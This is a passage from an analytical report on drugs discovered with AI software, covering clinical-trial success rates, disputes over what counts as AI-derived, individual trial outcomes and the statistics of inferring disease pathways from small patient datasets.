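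Programmes that companies stop for business reasons can raise or lower the rate, depending on how the analyst counts them. If two of the six Phase 2 failures had been business decisions and the analyst excluded them, the rate would rise from 40% to 50%. Comparing that rate with BIO's would be unfair, because BIO does not exclude such programmes. The opposite problem arises when a company drops a drug that seemed to have succeeded. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy report, describes how Recursion, one of the largest AI-native drug companies, stopped three programmes in May 2025, including one that had shown a positive signal in Phase 2.

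At least one bias runs in the other direction. AI-native pipelines contain a disproportionate number of cancer drugs, which have some of the lowest success rates in the industry, so comparing these pipelines with an average for all diseases slightly understates how well they have done.

The analysis came from BCG, a management consultancy (Health Tech World, *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans*, 2024). Consultancies advise drug makers on adopting new technology, so BCG has a commercial interest in AI looking useful. Its researchers were fairly careful about Phase 2 in the journal, but on the firm's website, Jayanth writes in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* that the findings show "benefits are beginning to manifest in clinical trials", which is a stronger claim than ten Phase 2 results can support.

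### Who decides that a drug is AI-derived

All these counts depend on what qualifies as an AI-derived drug, which has no official definition. The FDA doesn't classify medicines by whether AI helped to find them, and ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't tag them that way. IntuitionLabs describes a range of uses, from rentosertib, for which software picked the target and proposed the molecule, to programmes where AI sped up an existing process, for example by predicting a protein's shape or helping to design the trial. Stańczak and Niazi would put a drug near the latter end if its chemists used a machine-learning filter only late in their work, to screen out molecules with poor properties.

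Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda, shows how much the count can depend on what qualifies as AI-derived. In June 2026 it beat an approved rival in a Phase 3 trial, and Takeda plans to apply to the FDA for approval. Some people call it AI-discovered, but IntuitionLabs explains that it came from work that Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger began around 2016, using physics-based modelling against an already validated target. Such modelling calculates how tightly a molecule should bind from the forces between atoms, whereas machine learning infers it from examples. That makes zasocitinib a doubtful case, but if regulators approve it, the companies and investors involved will have an obvious incentive to call it the first AI drug.

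IntuitionLabs counts a drug as AI-discovered if the company behind it credits AI with much of the work on the target or the molecule. This rule is practical, but it leaves the decision to the company, which has the most to gain from the label. A company could also drop the label after a failure, which would make the remaining drugs look better. According to Scientific Computing World, the chemist Peter Coveney considers it debatable whether AI discovered these drugs at all.

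### The counts since 2023

The totals depend heavily on the definition used. In late 2023, roughly two dozen AI-designed programmes were in clinical development according to Medspark, a tracking outlet that IntuitionLabs cites, and 102 according to *Development and application of artificial intelligence in traditional Chinese medicine*. Medspark's total for early 2026, more than 173, is about seven times its own late-2023 figure and about 70% higher than 102.

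The most careful recent count seems to be an abstract from the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the main professional body for cancer doctors. IntuitionLabs reports its main figures:

| Count | Date | Programmes | How far they had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues | End of 2023 | 75 entered trials since 2015 | 24 finished Phase 1, 10 finished Phase 2 |
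| *Development and application of artificial intelligence in traditional Chinese medicine* | 2023 | 102 from 43 companies | 56 in Phase 1, 41 in Phase 2, 5 in Phase 3 |
| ASCO abstract | 2026 | 117 from 63 companies | 60 finished Phase 1, 8 finished Phase 2 |

The ASCO abstract lists more than twice as many drugs that finished Phase 1 as Jayatunga and colleagues did, but fewer that finished Phase 2. The total number of drugs that have finished a phase can't fall over time, so the two lists must differ in what they include. The newer list may leave out repurposed drugs, which can reach Phase 2 quickly. The two counts therefore don't form a trend. The ASCO figures, as IntuitionLabs gives them, also cover only how many drugs finished each phase, not how many succeeded, so they can't update the 87.5% and 40% success rates.

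According to the abstract, the median company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase 1 trial. Insilico took 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for animal safety studies, according to a survey that BioSpace cites. These figures are compatible because the first includes the time a company needs to build its software and team before it can start a project, but investors have to wait the longer time for results.

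### Phase 3 and approval

As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). The possible exception is baricitinib, an arthritis pill that was already on the market. Software from the London company BenevolentAI helped to identify it as a possible treatment for covid-19, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. Niazi lists it among the achievements of AI. It also fits this report's definition, since machine learning helped to choose the new use, but it doesn't show whether AI can produce a new medicine.

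Two new molecules with a strong claim to being called AI-derived are in Phase 3. One is rentosertib, whose first Phase 3 patient was treated on 9 September 2026. The other is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate:Biomedicines engineered with AI, whose first Phase 3 trial began in December 2025. Neither has Phase 3 results yet.

A looser definition includes drugs that do have results, and these are mixed. Zasocitinib succeeded. A schizophrenia drug from Sumitomo, which MedCity News (2023) calls AI-discovered, failed in Phase 3 in 2023, and the company blamed a high placebo response. Moderna and Merck have a cancer treatment in which software chooses the targets from each patient's tumour, and Merck has announced that its Phase 3 trial met its goals. In the Axios article *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) count this treatment as a notable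 late-stage use of AI but observe that the software makes decisions about individual patients rather than discovering a drug.

### Better molecules, or better medicines

The optimistic reading starts from the high Phase 1 success rate. Drugs often fail in Phase 1 because they harm people or because the body doesn't absorb or process them as intended. Both problems depend on the molecule, which is what design software works on. Stańczak and Niazi consider the high success rate consistent with better early design, though they don't think it proves that AI was the cause. PitchBook credits better target selection, which is less convincing because Phase 1 trials can rarely show whether a target matters in the disease.

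If fewer drugs failed in Phase 1, more would reach Phase 2, where a company can find out whether they work. That would be valuable even if nothing else improved, provided the additional drugs were as good as the usual ones. They might not be, because a small company with only one or two drugs may be less willing than others to drop a weak one in Phase 1, which would raise its Phase 1 success rate and lower its Phase 2 rate. The 40% Phase 2 success rate shows no sign of this, but ten results are too few to reveal a drop of ten percentage points.

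AI could also lead to more medicines without a higher success rate, if faster and cheaper discovery lets companies afford more attempts. But finding the molecule is a small part of the cost of developing a drug. Santoro (2026) argues that AI has transformed the search for molecules, which was never the expensive, failure-prone part of making a medicine. An investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski makes a similar point about the cost of Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials.

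The most prominent sceptical review so far appeared in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. According to Primack and Rychlewski, it calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". It found that AI has become good at identifying drug candidates but has done little to show that its predictions hold up in human biology, and that AI-derived drugs face the same Phase 2 bottleneck as other drugs. It attributes much of the problem to cell data, some of which is too sparse and most of which is too messy to learn from.

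David Shaywitz, who co-wrote the review, argues in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that better odds around Phase 2 would do more for drug development than an equal improvement elsewhere, yet much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules that bind to a target because data on binding are plentiful. At Chancellor's rates, the overall approval rate would roughly double if every drug passed Phase 1 and more than triple if every drug passed Phase 2. Shaywitz also notes that public databases hold more than a million molecules known to act on a biological target, while only thousands of drugs have reached the market. Finding more such molecules may not do much to increase the number of drugs that reach the market.

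The review covers drugs whose developers chose their targets years ago, with older software, so its results may not apply to drugs designed with today's models. Those drugs will take several years to get through Phase 2, and until then there will be almost no evidence for or against better efficacy. Researchers would need results from about 170 drugs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true Phase 2 success rate of 40% from one of 30%. The ASCO abstract reported eight that had finished.

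## AI-derived drugs one by one: what their trials found

Pooled rates don't show why a particular drug failed, so this section looks at individual trials. The table lists ten AI-derived or arguably AI-derived drugs whose status is public. The first six failed or were dropped by their makers, and the other four have succeeded or are still in development.

| Drug and company | Disease | What the software did | Status in December 2026 |
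|---|---|---|---|
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis | Picked the target | Dropped in 2025 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Picked the target | Failed in Phase 2 in 2023 |
| REC-994, Recursion | Cerebral cavernous malformation | Picked an existing compound | Dropped in 2025 |
| EXS-21546, Exscientia | Kidney and lung cancer | Designed the molecule | Dropped in 2023 |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Helped to design the molecule | Dropped in 2025 |
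| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed the molecule | Dropped in 2022 |
| Rentosertib, Insilico | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Picked the target and proposed the molecule | In Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Helped to choose the molecule | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Baricitinib, BenevolentAI's suggestion | Covid-19 | Suggested a new use | Approved in 2022 |
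| Intismeran autogene, Moderna and Merck | Melanoma | Chooses targets for each patient | Met its Phase 3 goals |

A drug can fail because the molecule is toxic or never reaches the right tissue, or because its target doesn't drive the disease. It can also fail because the company tests it in the wrong patients or decides it won't earn enough. Most of the six failures fit more than one of these explanations.

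### Biological ideas that did not hold up in patients

VRG50635 is the clearest case of a target that failed. Verge Genomics, a Californian company, developed the drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease in which motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles, die and patients gradually lose the ability to move and breathe. Verge's AI platform, Converge, identified the enzyme PIKfyve as the target, according to the conference abstract *Sensitivity of Digital Clinical Biomarker Endpoints to Detect Disease Progression*. Horak points out in *Verge Starts First-in-human Trial of Its Novel PIKfyve Inhibitor for ALS* that a 2018 study also linked PIKfyve to ALS, so researchers may also have found the target without the software. In laboratory dishes, VRG50635 substantially reduced the death of motor neurons.

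Verge first tested the drug's safety in 80 healthy volunteers and then gave it to patients. Cadavid, Scannevin and colleagues (2026), in *Top Line Results of the Phase 1b, Open-label, Multiple Ascending Dose*, report that 54 people enrolled and 50 started treatment. Doses rose from 400 to 600 and then 800 mg a day if the patient could tolerate them. There was no placebo group, so the researchers compared each patient's decline during treatment with the decline in the eight weeks before it.

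The drug reached the nervous system. Eleven patients had a spinal tap at week 32, and the fluid contained more than enough of the active drug to block 90% of PIKfyve's activity. Yet patients lost function about as fast as before, and those with more of the drug in their bodies did no better. Blood levels of neurofilament light, a protein that damaged nerve fibres release, rose quickly and stayed high. Cadavid and colleagues think the drug made cells secrete more of this protein. If so, the rise need not mean more nerves were dying.

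The drug failed an efficacy analysis that Verge had specified in advance, according to Fierce Biotech's *Verge Genomics drops sole clinical candidate*. The company ended the trial, gave up its only drug in human testing and returned to focusing on its software. The most likely explanation is that blocking PIKfyve doesn't slow ALS in people, although a small benefit could have gone unnoticed without a placebo group. About a third of the patients also stopped before reaching 600 mg.

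BEN-2293, an eczema ointment from BenevolentAI, failed in a placebo-controlled trial. The company's platform had suggested treating eczema by blocking three related receptors, TrkA, TrkB and TrkC, which respond to nerve growth factor and similar proteins. The company hoped that blocking all three would relieve both itch and inflammation. In the main part of the trial, 91 adults with mild to moderate eczema applied either BEN-2293 (49 people) or a placebo ointment (42 people) to the affected skin twice a day for 28 days.

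BenevolentAI (2023) opened its announcement by saying that the trial had met its primary endpoint, which was safety. The drug did not significantly beat placebo on itch or eczema severity. A summary for participants on the website of the UK's Health Research Authority, *Safety, Tolerability, PK and Efficacy of BEN2293 in mild-moderate AD*, reports that skin biopsies showed the ointment was well absorbed, so the drug probably reached the tissue it was meant for. Most people's eczema improved on BEN-2293, which would have made the trial look like a success without a placebo group, but the improvement was probably not significantly greater than on placebo.

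The evidence against the target is weaker here than for PIKfyve, because good absorption doesn't prove that the ointment blocked the receptors, and four weeks may have been too short. The failure was still expensive for the company, which had planned to license the drug to a dermatology business later that year, according to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D*.

REC-994 came from a search that started with diseased cells instead of a drug target. Recursion tested it for cerebral cavernous malformation (CCM), in which clusters of enlarged, leaky blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. *Bringing CCM into a dish*, a review of laboratory models of the disease, describes how Gibson and colleagues switched off CCM2, one of the genes behind the disease, in human blood-vessel cells. The junctions between the cells came apart, and abnormal fibres formed inside the cells. The team looked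 for drugs that reversed these changes, then tested the promising ones further, including in mice. The two that did well were vitamin D3 and tempol, which removes superoxide, a damaging form of oxygen. Recursion developed tempol as REC-994 and says the search used the earliest version of its present AI platform.

The Phase 2 trial randomly assigned 62 patients to 200 mg, 400 mg or placebo for a year. It mainly tested safety, and no safety problems appeared. Recursion (2024) first reported that neither patients nor doctors had seen an improvement, but that scans showed a possible reduction in lesion size at the higher dose. Recursion (2025) gave fuller results, in which lesions shrank in 10 of the 20 patients on 400 mg (50%) and 5 of the 18 on placebo (28%). If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that favourable about one time in seven. Patients on 400 mg also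 seemed to function better after a year, but more of them had started out badly disabled, which left more room for improvement.

Most patients then continued into an extension of the trial, in which those who had been on placebo switched to 400 mg. The patients who switched showed no promising trend. The earlier trend in those who stayed on 400 mg disappeared, and by May 2025 their results were indistinguishable from the normal course of the disease, according to the quarterly report in which Recursion (2025) ended the programme. Superoxide may matter less in human lesions than in mice, or too little of the drug may have reached the brain, but the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

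The REC-994 extension is a reason to be careful with early results from other drugs. In the same report, Recursion announced that another of its drugs, REC-4881, had reduced bowel polyps by a median of 43% in the first six patients with an inherited polyp disease. There was no placebo group, and one of the six got much worse. Recursion has since reported more positive results for REC-4881, but REC-994 also looked promising after a year.

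### Too little room between benefit and harm

The problem with EXS-21546 was its therapeutic index, the gap between the dose that works and the dose that harms. Exscientia's software designed the molecule in eight months, and the drug became the first AI-designed cancer immunotherapy to enter human trials, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Many tumours contain a lot of adenosine, which restrains nearby immune cells by acting on a receptor called A2A. EXS-21546 blocks A2A, which should free those cells to attack the tumour.

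Exscientia tested EXS-21546 in a Phase 1/2 trial in kidney and lung cancers, and planned to combine it with a checkpoint inhibitor, an immunotherapy that releases a different brake on immune cells. It ended the trial in 2023 because it had come to believe, partly from another company's results, that a drug must block A2A strongly and for a long time to have any effect. Its modelling of the laboratory and patient data suggested that EXS-21546 would struggle to do that at a tolerable dose.

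On this account, the problem was the molecule, and a better one against the same receptor might still work. Exscientia said it still believed in A2A, but it was also offering the programme to potential partners, so it had a reason to speak well of the target. pharmaphorum's *Exscientia trims pipeline to focus on top cancer prospects* presents the same decision as part of a move to concentrate on two other drugs. A count of failures could therefore classify EXS-21546 under either drug properties or business strategy.

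SGR-2921 did more obvious harm. Schrödinger, the software company that worked with Nimbus on zasocitinib, developed it. The company relies heavily on physics-based modelling, so the drug counts as AI-derived only under a loose definition. SGR-2921 blocks CDC7, an enzyme that helps cells start copying their DNA. Leukaemia cells should be especially vulnerable to such a drug because they divide quickly, and in laboratory studies it worked both alone and combined with other drugs.

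The Phase 1 trial gave increasing doses of SGR-2921 to people with acute myeloid leukaemia that had come back or resisted treatment, and to people with a related bone marrow disorder. Schrödinger saw early signs that the drug was working. But it concluded that the drug had contributed to the deaths of two patients, and stopped development in August 2025 (Fierce Biotech, *Schrödinger abandons CDC7 inhibitor after therapy is linked to 2 patient deaths*). Both patients were taking SGR-2921 alone (Beaney, 2025, *Schrödinger ends development of blood cancer drug after patient deaths*). The company had planned to combine it with standard leukaemia drugs, which have serious side effects of their own, and decided that this would now be too difficult.

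Two deaths in a small trial aren't enough to tell whether the danger came from SGR-2921 itself or from blocking its target, CDC7. A more selective molecule could avoid the problem if SGR-2921 caused harm by acting on some other protein, but every drug against CDC7 would share it if the harm came from blocking CDC7 in healthy cells. Results from similar drugs could settle the question, but Oncology Pipeline counts only two other active CDC7 projects.

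### Stops with a business reason or none

DSP-1181 is often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. It activates a serotonin receptor called 5-HT1A, and its developers hoped this would relieve obsessive-compulsive disorder. Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma supplied its knowledge of that receptor family, and Exscientia supplied the design software. They found the molecule in less than 12 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years, according to the University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia joint development new drug candidate begins* (2020). They made and tested only about 350 compounds.

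DSP-1181 entered a Phase 1 trial in Japan in January 2020 and was dropped by 2022 without entering Phase 2. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*, found no specific scientific reason on the public record and declined to guess at one. In May 2026, Sumitomo Pharma's *Profiles of Major Products under Development* (2026) still listed DSP-0038, a drug for psychosis in Alzheimer's disease that came from the same collaboration and, like DSP-1181, activates 5-HT1A. A general loss of confidence in the receptor or the AI software is therefore an unlikely reason for dropping DSP-1181.

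Recursion also stopped REC-3964 in May 2025, giving a commercial reason. The drug was meant to prevent repeat infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium, but newer treatments had cut the recurrence rate to about 5%, so few patients would have needed it. The company decided to look for a buyer for the drug. In the same announcement it stopped REC-2282, a drug for a genetic disease that causes tumours on nerves, because the tumours had hardly shrunk. In its summary, Recursion attributed all of these decisions to a "strategic, data-driven review". Anyone who read only that line might count the stopping of REC-994 and REC-2282 as business decisions, although both drugs had given disappointing results in patients.

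### Whether the wrong patients explain any of the failures

None of the six failures was clearly caused by the choice of patients, though BenevolentAI raised that possibility for BEN-2293. After the drug missed its goals, the company analyzed the results by how much skin the eczema covered and found that the drug seemed to work better in people with more extensive disease (p = 0.0296). It predicted a significant benefit for people with at least 20% of their skin affected.

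A p-value of 0.03 is much weaker evidence after the main comparison has failed. If the drug does nothing and researchers check ten unrelated patient features, such as age, sex and weight, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. BenevolentAI did not disclose how many features it had examined. Disease extent was a sensible feature to check, since people with worse eczema have more room to improve, but only a new trial in such patients could confirm the result.

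In the VRG50635 trial, patients who stopped treatment early tended to be older and to have more severe ALS. Those who remained were therefore generally healthier, which should have made the drug look good, but they still showed no benefit.

Exscientia developed a gene signature, a pattern of activity across several genes, to identify tumours with high adenosine. It planned to select patients with these tumours because it expected them to respond best to EXS-21546, but it gave up on the drug before testing this in a large trial.

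### What one case cannot show about the software

A single failure is very weak evidence against the software behind a drug, because most drugs fail anyway. At Chancellor's rates, about 6.7% of drugs that enter Phase 1 are eventually approved. If a good AI platform doubled this to 13.4%, about 87 of every 100 drugs would still fail, compared with 93 without it. Six drugs picked at random would all fail about 42% of the time with the better platform and 66% of the time without it. The six drugs here are weaker evidence still, because they are on the list because they failed.

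A success would be twice as likely with the better platform, so it is stronger evidence than a failure, but it could still easily be luck. Either way, nobody knows what the company would have found without the software, because nobody developed a second ALS drug by conventional means and tested it alongside VRG50635.

The VRG50635 results are strong evidence against PIKfyve as a target in ALS, but they are little help in judging how well Converge chooses targets in general. For that, researchers would need results for many of the targets it chose, including those Verge never pursued.

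### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most informative of the drugs still in trials, because software picked both its target, TNIK, and its molecule. According to AIAIAI.FYI, a lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

Its 12-week Phase 2 trial involved 71 patients at 22 sites in China. The most publicised result concerns forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after the deepest possible breath. It falls as pulmonary fibrosis gets worse. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

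The difference of about 119 mL would be impressive if it held up, because the two drugs that *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists as approved for the disease, pirfenidone and nintedanib, only slow the decline. But the groups were small, and the test depends on how hard a patient blows. If two people in a group of 18 each blew 500 mL more at the second test for reasons unrelated to the drug, the group's average would rise by 56 mL, nearly half the difference. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years.

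The Phase 3 trial is larger and lasts a year, which should deal with both problems. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. All of its centres are in China, like those of the Phase 2 trial, so even a good result would leave some doubt about how the drug works in other populations. If the trial fails, the likely explanations will be that TNIK is a poor target or that the small Phase 2 trial made it look more promising than it was.

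GB-0895, an asthma antibody from Generate:Biomedicines, blocks TSLP, a protein involved in airway inflammation. Its trials will test a narrower use of AI, which was to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body so that patients need an injection only every six months. The main results of the two Phase 3 trials, each with a planned 786 people, are expected between late 2028 and early 2029.

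### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval of the new molecules. It is a pill that blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals. In two Phase 3 trials in moderate to severe plaque psoriasis, 69% to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. In a separate trial, Takeda compared it with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that also blocks TYK2. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, over 2.5 times the rate on deucravacitinib, according to IntuitionLabs. In September 2026 the FDA accepted Takeda's application for approval under priority review, and it is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. Europe's regulator is also reviewing the drug.

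These results are much stronger than rentosertib's, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but software didn't find the target. Bristol Myers Squibb had already won approval for another TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, in 2022. According to AIAIAI.FYI, even Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, has declined to call the Nimbus molecule the first AI drug to win approval, because it dates from 2020.

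If the FDA approves zasocitinib, that will be good evidence that computation can help chemists make a better molecule against a target already known to work. This is useful even when, as here, the older drug was itself a success. But approval would not show whether software can choose good targets, and the choice of target is probably why VRG50635 failed.

### Baricitinib

In February 2020, BenevolentAI researchers used software to look for an existing drug that could treat covid-19. They searched a knowledge graph, a database that links drugs, proteins and diseases, and within days identified baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Sharma and colleagues describe two reasons for the choice. The drug blocks AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells, and it calms the excessive inflammation that makes severe covid-19 dangerous.

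Trials in hospitalised patients showed that baricitinib helped. The FDA authorised emergency use in November 2020, about nine months after the prediction, and gave full approval in 2022. Developers of new molecules can't expect to move that fast, because doctors already knew baricitinib's safe dose and side effects, and regulators were hurrying during the pandemic.

The trials measured how patients fared, so they don't show which of the two reasons was right. Dexamethasone, a steroid that reduces inflammation, also helped patients with severe covid-19. Baricitinib may have worked in much the same way, in which case its effect on viral entry, the more original part of the software's suggestion, may have contributed little. The prediction was valuable to patients either way, but a doctor who knew that severe covid-19 involved runaway inflammation could have chosen the same drug without a knowledge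 graph.

### The personalised cancer vaccine

Moderna and Merck use an algorithm to design their cancer vaccine, intismeran autogene, for each patient. Laboratory staff compare the genetic sequence of the patient's tumour with that of healthy tissue to find the mutations. The algorithm then predicts which mutations produce protein fragments that the immune system is likely to recognise. Moderna makes a messenger RNA vaccine that carries instructions for making them. The patient's cells then produce the fragments, which should train immune cells to attack any remaining cancer.

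The companies tested the vaccine with Keytruda, a checkpoint inhibitor that Merck already sells, in patients who had had their melanoma surgically removed. Merck has announced that the Phase 3 trial, INTerpath-001, met its goals for recurrence-free survival, the time patients live without the cancer coming back, and for survival without spread to distant parts of the body. Among late-stage results for AI-related treatments, this one comes closest to testing a biological prediction, because the vaccine could hardly work if the algorithm chose fragments that the immune system ignores.

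The trial still can't show how much the algorithm adds. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the vaccine with one built from mutations chosen at random or by a simple rule, such as picking those most active in the tumour. A simple rule might do nearly as well, because each vaccine contains many fragments and only a few may need to work.

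## Why a small dataset cannot pin down a biological pathway

VRG50635 probably failed because its target doesn't drive ALS in people. Software that chooses targets often has to learn from tissue samples of a few hundred patients at most, with thousands of measurements for each. According to statistical theory, that is rarely enough to work out a pathway. More patients would solve part of the problem, but even a million wouldn't solve the rest, because measurements of undisturbed tissue can't show which molecule acts on which.

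### More genes than patients

Suppose a researcher measures the activity of 20,000 genes, roughly the number of protein-coding genes in a human cell, in lung tissue from 100 patients. To find the genes linked to how fast the disease progresses, she tests each one and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05. If no gene were linked to progression, 5% would still pass on average, which is 1,000 genes. If 50 genes are linked and all of them pass, her list has about 1,050 genes, and fewer than one in 20 of those is linked to progression.

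The usual remedy is a stricter p-value cut-off of 0.0000025, which is 5% divided by the 20,000 tests. This makes even one false gene unlikely. But with 100 patients, a gene then needs a correlation with the disease of about 0.45 to get onto the list, instead of about 0.2. (Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly.) A gene whose true correlation is 0.3 would pass only about one time in 20. The stricter cut-off therefore replaces a list of mostly false genes with one that misses most of the real genes.

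A pathway also consists of links between genes, and there are far more possible links to test than genes. With 20,000 genes, there are about 200 million possible pairs (20,000 × 19,999 ÷ 2). At the 5% level, about 10 million pairs would pass by chance, and a cut-off strict enough to prevent this would require a correlation of nearly 0.6.

Combining the genes in one model makes the problem worse. A model with one weight per gene has 20,000 weights to estimate from only 100 patients. Using almost any 100 genes, it can match every patient's outcome exactly, even if the outcomes are random. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence that those genes affect the outcome.

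In the early 2000s, several groups published lists of genes whose activity was linked to breast cancer survival. Ein-Dor (2005) reports that only 17 genes appeared on both a list of 456 and a list of 231, and that a third list shared two genes with the longer of these. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, attribute the small overlap mainly to the studies having too few patients. They calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients before two such lists typically had half their genes in common.

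### How many patients a prediction model needs

Predicting an outcome is easier than explaining it, and statisticians have worked out how many patients even prediction requires. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, give this formula for a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome:

n = p ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

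Here n is the number of patients and ln is the natural logarithm. p is the number of parameters, which includes every weight the developer considers, even those for variables that the final model leaves out. S is the shrinkage factor, which measures overfitting. A value of 0.9 means that the model's effects are too strong for new patients and need to shrink by about 10%. R² is the Cox-Snell R-squared, a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes the model should explain. Its maximum is 0.75 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.33 when 5% do.

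With 20 parameters, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.1, the calculation is:

1 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.889, and ln(0.889) = −0.1178

n = 20 ÷ (−0.1 × −0.1178) = 1,698 patients

The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how well a model fits its own training data. A useless parameter raises it by about 1 on average, because it fits some of the noise. If a model with 20 parameters scores 200, about 20 of those points come from noise, so S is 1 − 20/200, or 0.9. With R² at 0.1, the model needs 1,698 patients to reach that score. With 100 patients it would score about 32, of which 20 would be noise. S would then fall to about 0.37, and nearly two-thirds of the model's apparent effect would disappear in new patients.

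A model needs about 85 patients per parameter, so one with 2,000 parameters needs about 170,000 patients, and one with a weight for every gene needs 1.7 million. The 100 patients in the lung study are enough for only one parameter. A stronger signal reduces the number needed, but even if R² were 0.5, the 2,000-parameter model would need about 25,000 patients.

These figures apply to ordinary regression. Riley and colleagues warn that machine-learning methods could need more than ten times as many events (patients who have the outcome) for each predictor, because they try many more combinations of the same variables.

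Many developers never do the sample size calculation, as the title of a systematic review, *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, indicates. Others do it wrongly. *Integration of digital physicalomics and dual-fluid metabolomics flux ratios*, a study of early kidney disease in diabetes, prints the formula and uses 15 candidate variables, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.25. It reports a minimum of about 255 patients, which its group of 282 exceeds, but those inputs give 461. It also divides its 100 cases of kidney disease by the eight variables in the final model, which gives 12.5 cases per variable and satisfies an old rule of thumb of at least ten. Counting all 15 candidates, as Riley and colleagues recommend, gives 6.7.

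Large databases of health records can meet the sample size requirement. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* describes a model of pregnancy complications with 118 parameters, which required an estimated 12,196 deliveries. The dataset had 13,360. Hospitals record thousands of births, but few research groups can collect lung tissue from even a few hundred people with pulmonary fibrosis.

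### Three pathways with the same correlations

A model trained on enough patients can predict well in similar patients and still be useless for choosing a drug target. Take three genes, A, B and C, where C makes a scar protein that a company wants to reduce. Among other possibilities, A may act on B, which acts on C (A→B→C), the chain may run the other way (A←B←C), or B may act on both A and C (A←B→C).

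Suppose the correlation between A and B is 0.8 and the correlation between B and C is 0.5. In the chain A→B→C, on a standardised scale, a one-unit rise in A raises B by 0.8 units, which raises C by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 units, so the correlation between A and C is 0.4. The reversed chain, C→B→A, gives the same product. In the third case, B drives A with strength 0.8 and C with strength 0.5, and A and C are again correlated at 0.4 because they share a cause.

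Comparing only patients who have the same level of B cannot separate the three pathways, because the correlation between A and C disappears in every case. If the genes' levels follow ordinary bell curves, the three pathways produce identical patterns in every respect, so even a million patients would not help. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes such pathways as belonging to one Markov equivalence class, a group of graphs that no test of this kind can tell apart.

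A drug company needs to know which of them is true:

| True pathway | Effect on C of blocking A | Effect on C of blocking B |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | C falls | C falls |
| A←B←C | None | None |
| A←B→C | None | C falls |

One arrangement leaves its own pattern. If A and C both act on B (A→B←C), then A and C are uncorrelated in the whole group but correlated among patients with the same level of B. If B is high and A is low, C probably raised B. Researchers can also distinguish equivalent pathways by assuming a particular mathematical form for the effects or the noise, as *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021) explains. The answer may be wrong if the assumption is wrong, and the assumption is hard to check with 100 patients.

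The number of possible pathways grows extremely fast as genes are added. *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 25 ways to connect three genes with arrows that never form a loop, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to connect ten. A computer that checked a billion of these graphs every second would need about 130 years to check all the ten-gene graphs. The programs in use avoid checking every graph by starting with every gene linked to every other and removing a link whenever two genes turn out to be unrelated once other genes are held constant.

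This shortcut depends on many separate statistical tests, which are unreliable in small samples. With 100 patients, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the program will probably delete a real direct link weaker than that. Averin and colleagues explain that one such mistake can lead to others, because the program uses the links it has removed to work out which way the remaining ones point.

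### What experiments on cells add

Perturbing genes can distinguish between pathways that observation alone cannot. When an experimenter silences gene A, the rest of the cell no longer controls A's level, so whatever changes afterwards must be downstream of A. If C falls, A acts on C, perhaps through other genes. In the table above, silencing A and then B gives a different pair of results for each of the three pathways.

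Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) proved in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that N − 1 experiments on one variable at a time are always enough to find every causal arrow among N variables, and that in the worst case no smaller number will do. That means two experiments for three genes and 19,999 for 20,000 genes. If researchers can change many genes independently in the same experiment, the number drops to about log₂(N) + 1, which is 15 for 20,000 genes. This is possible because each experiment changes about half the genes and tests their effects on the other half, which covers about 100 million pairs at once.

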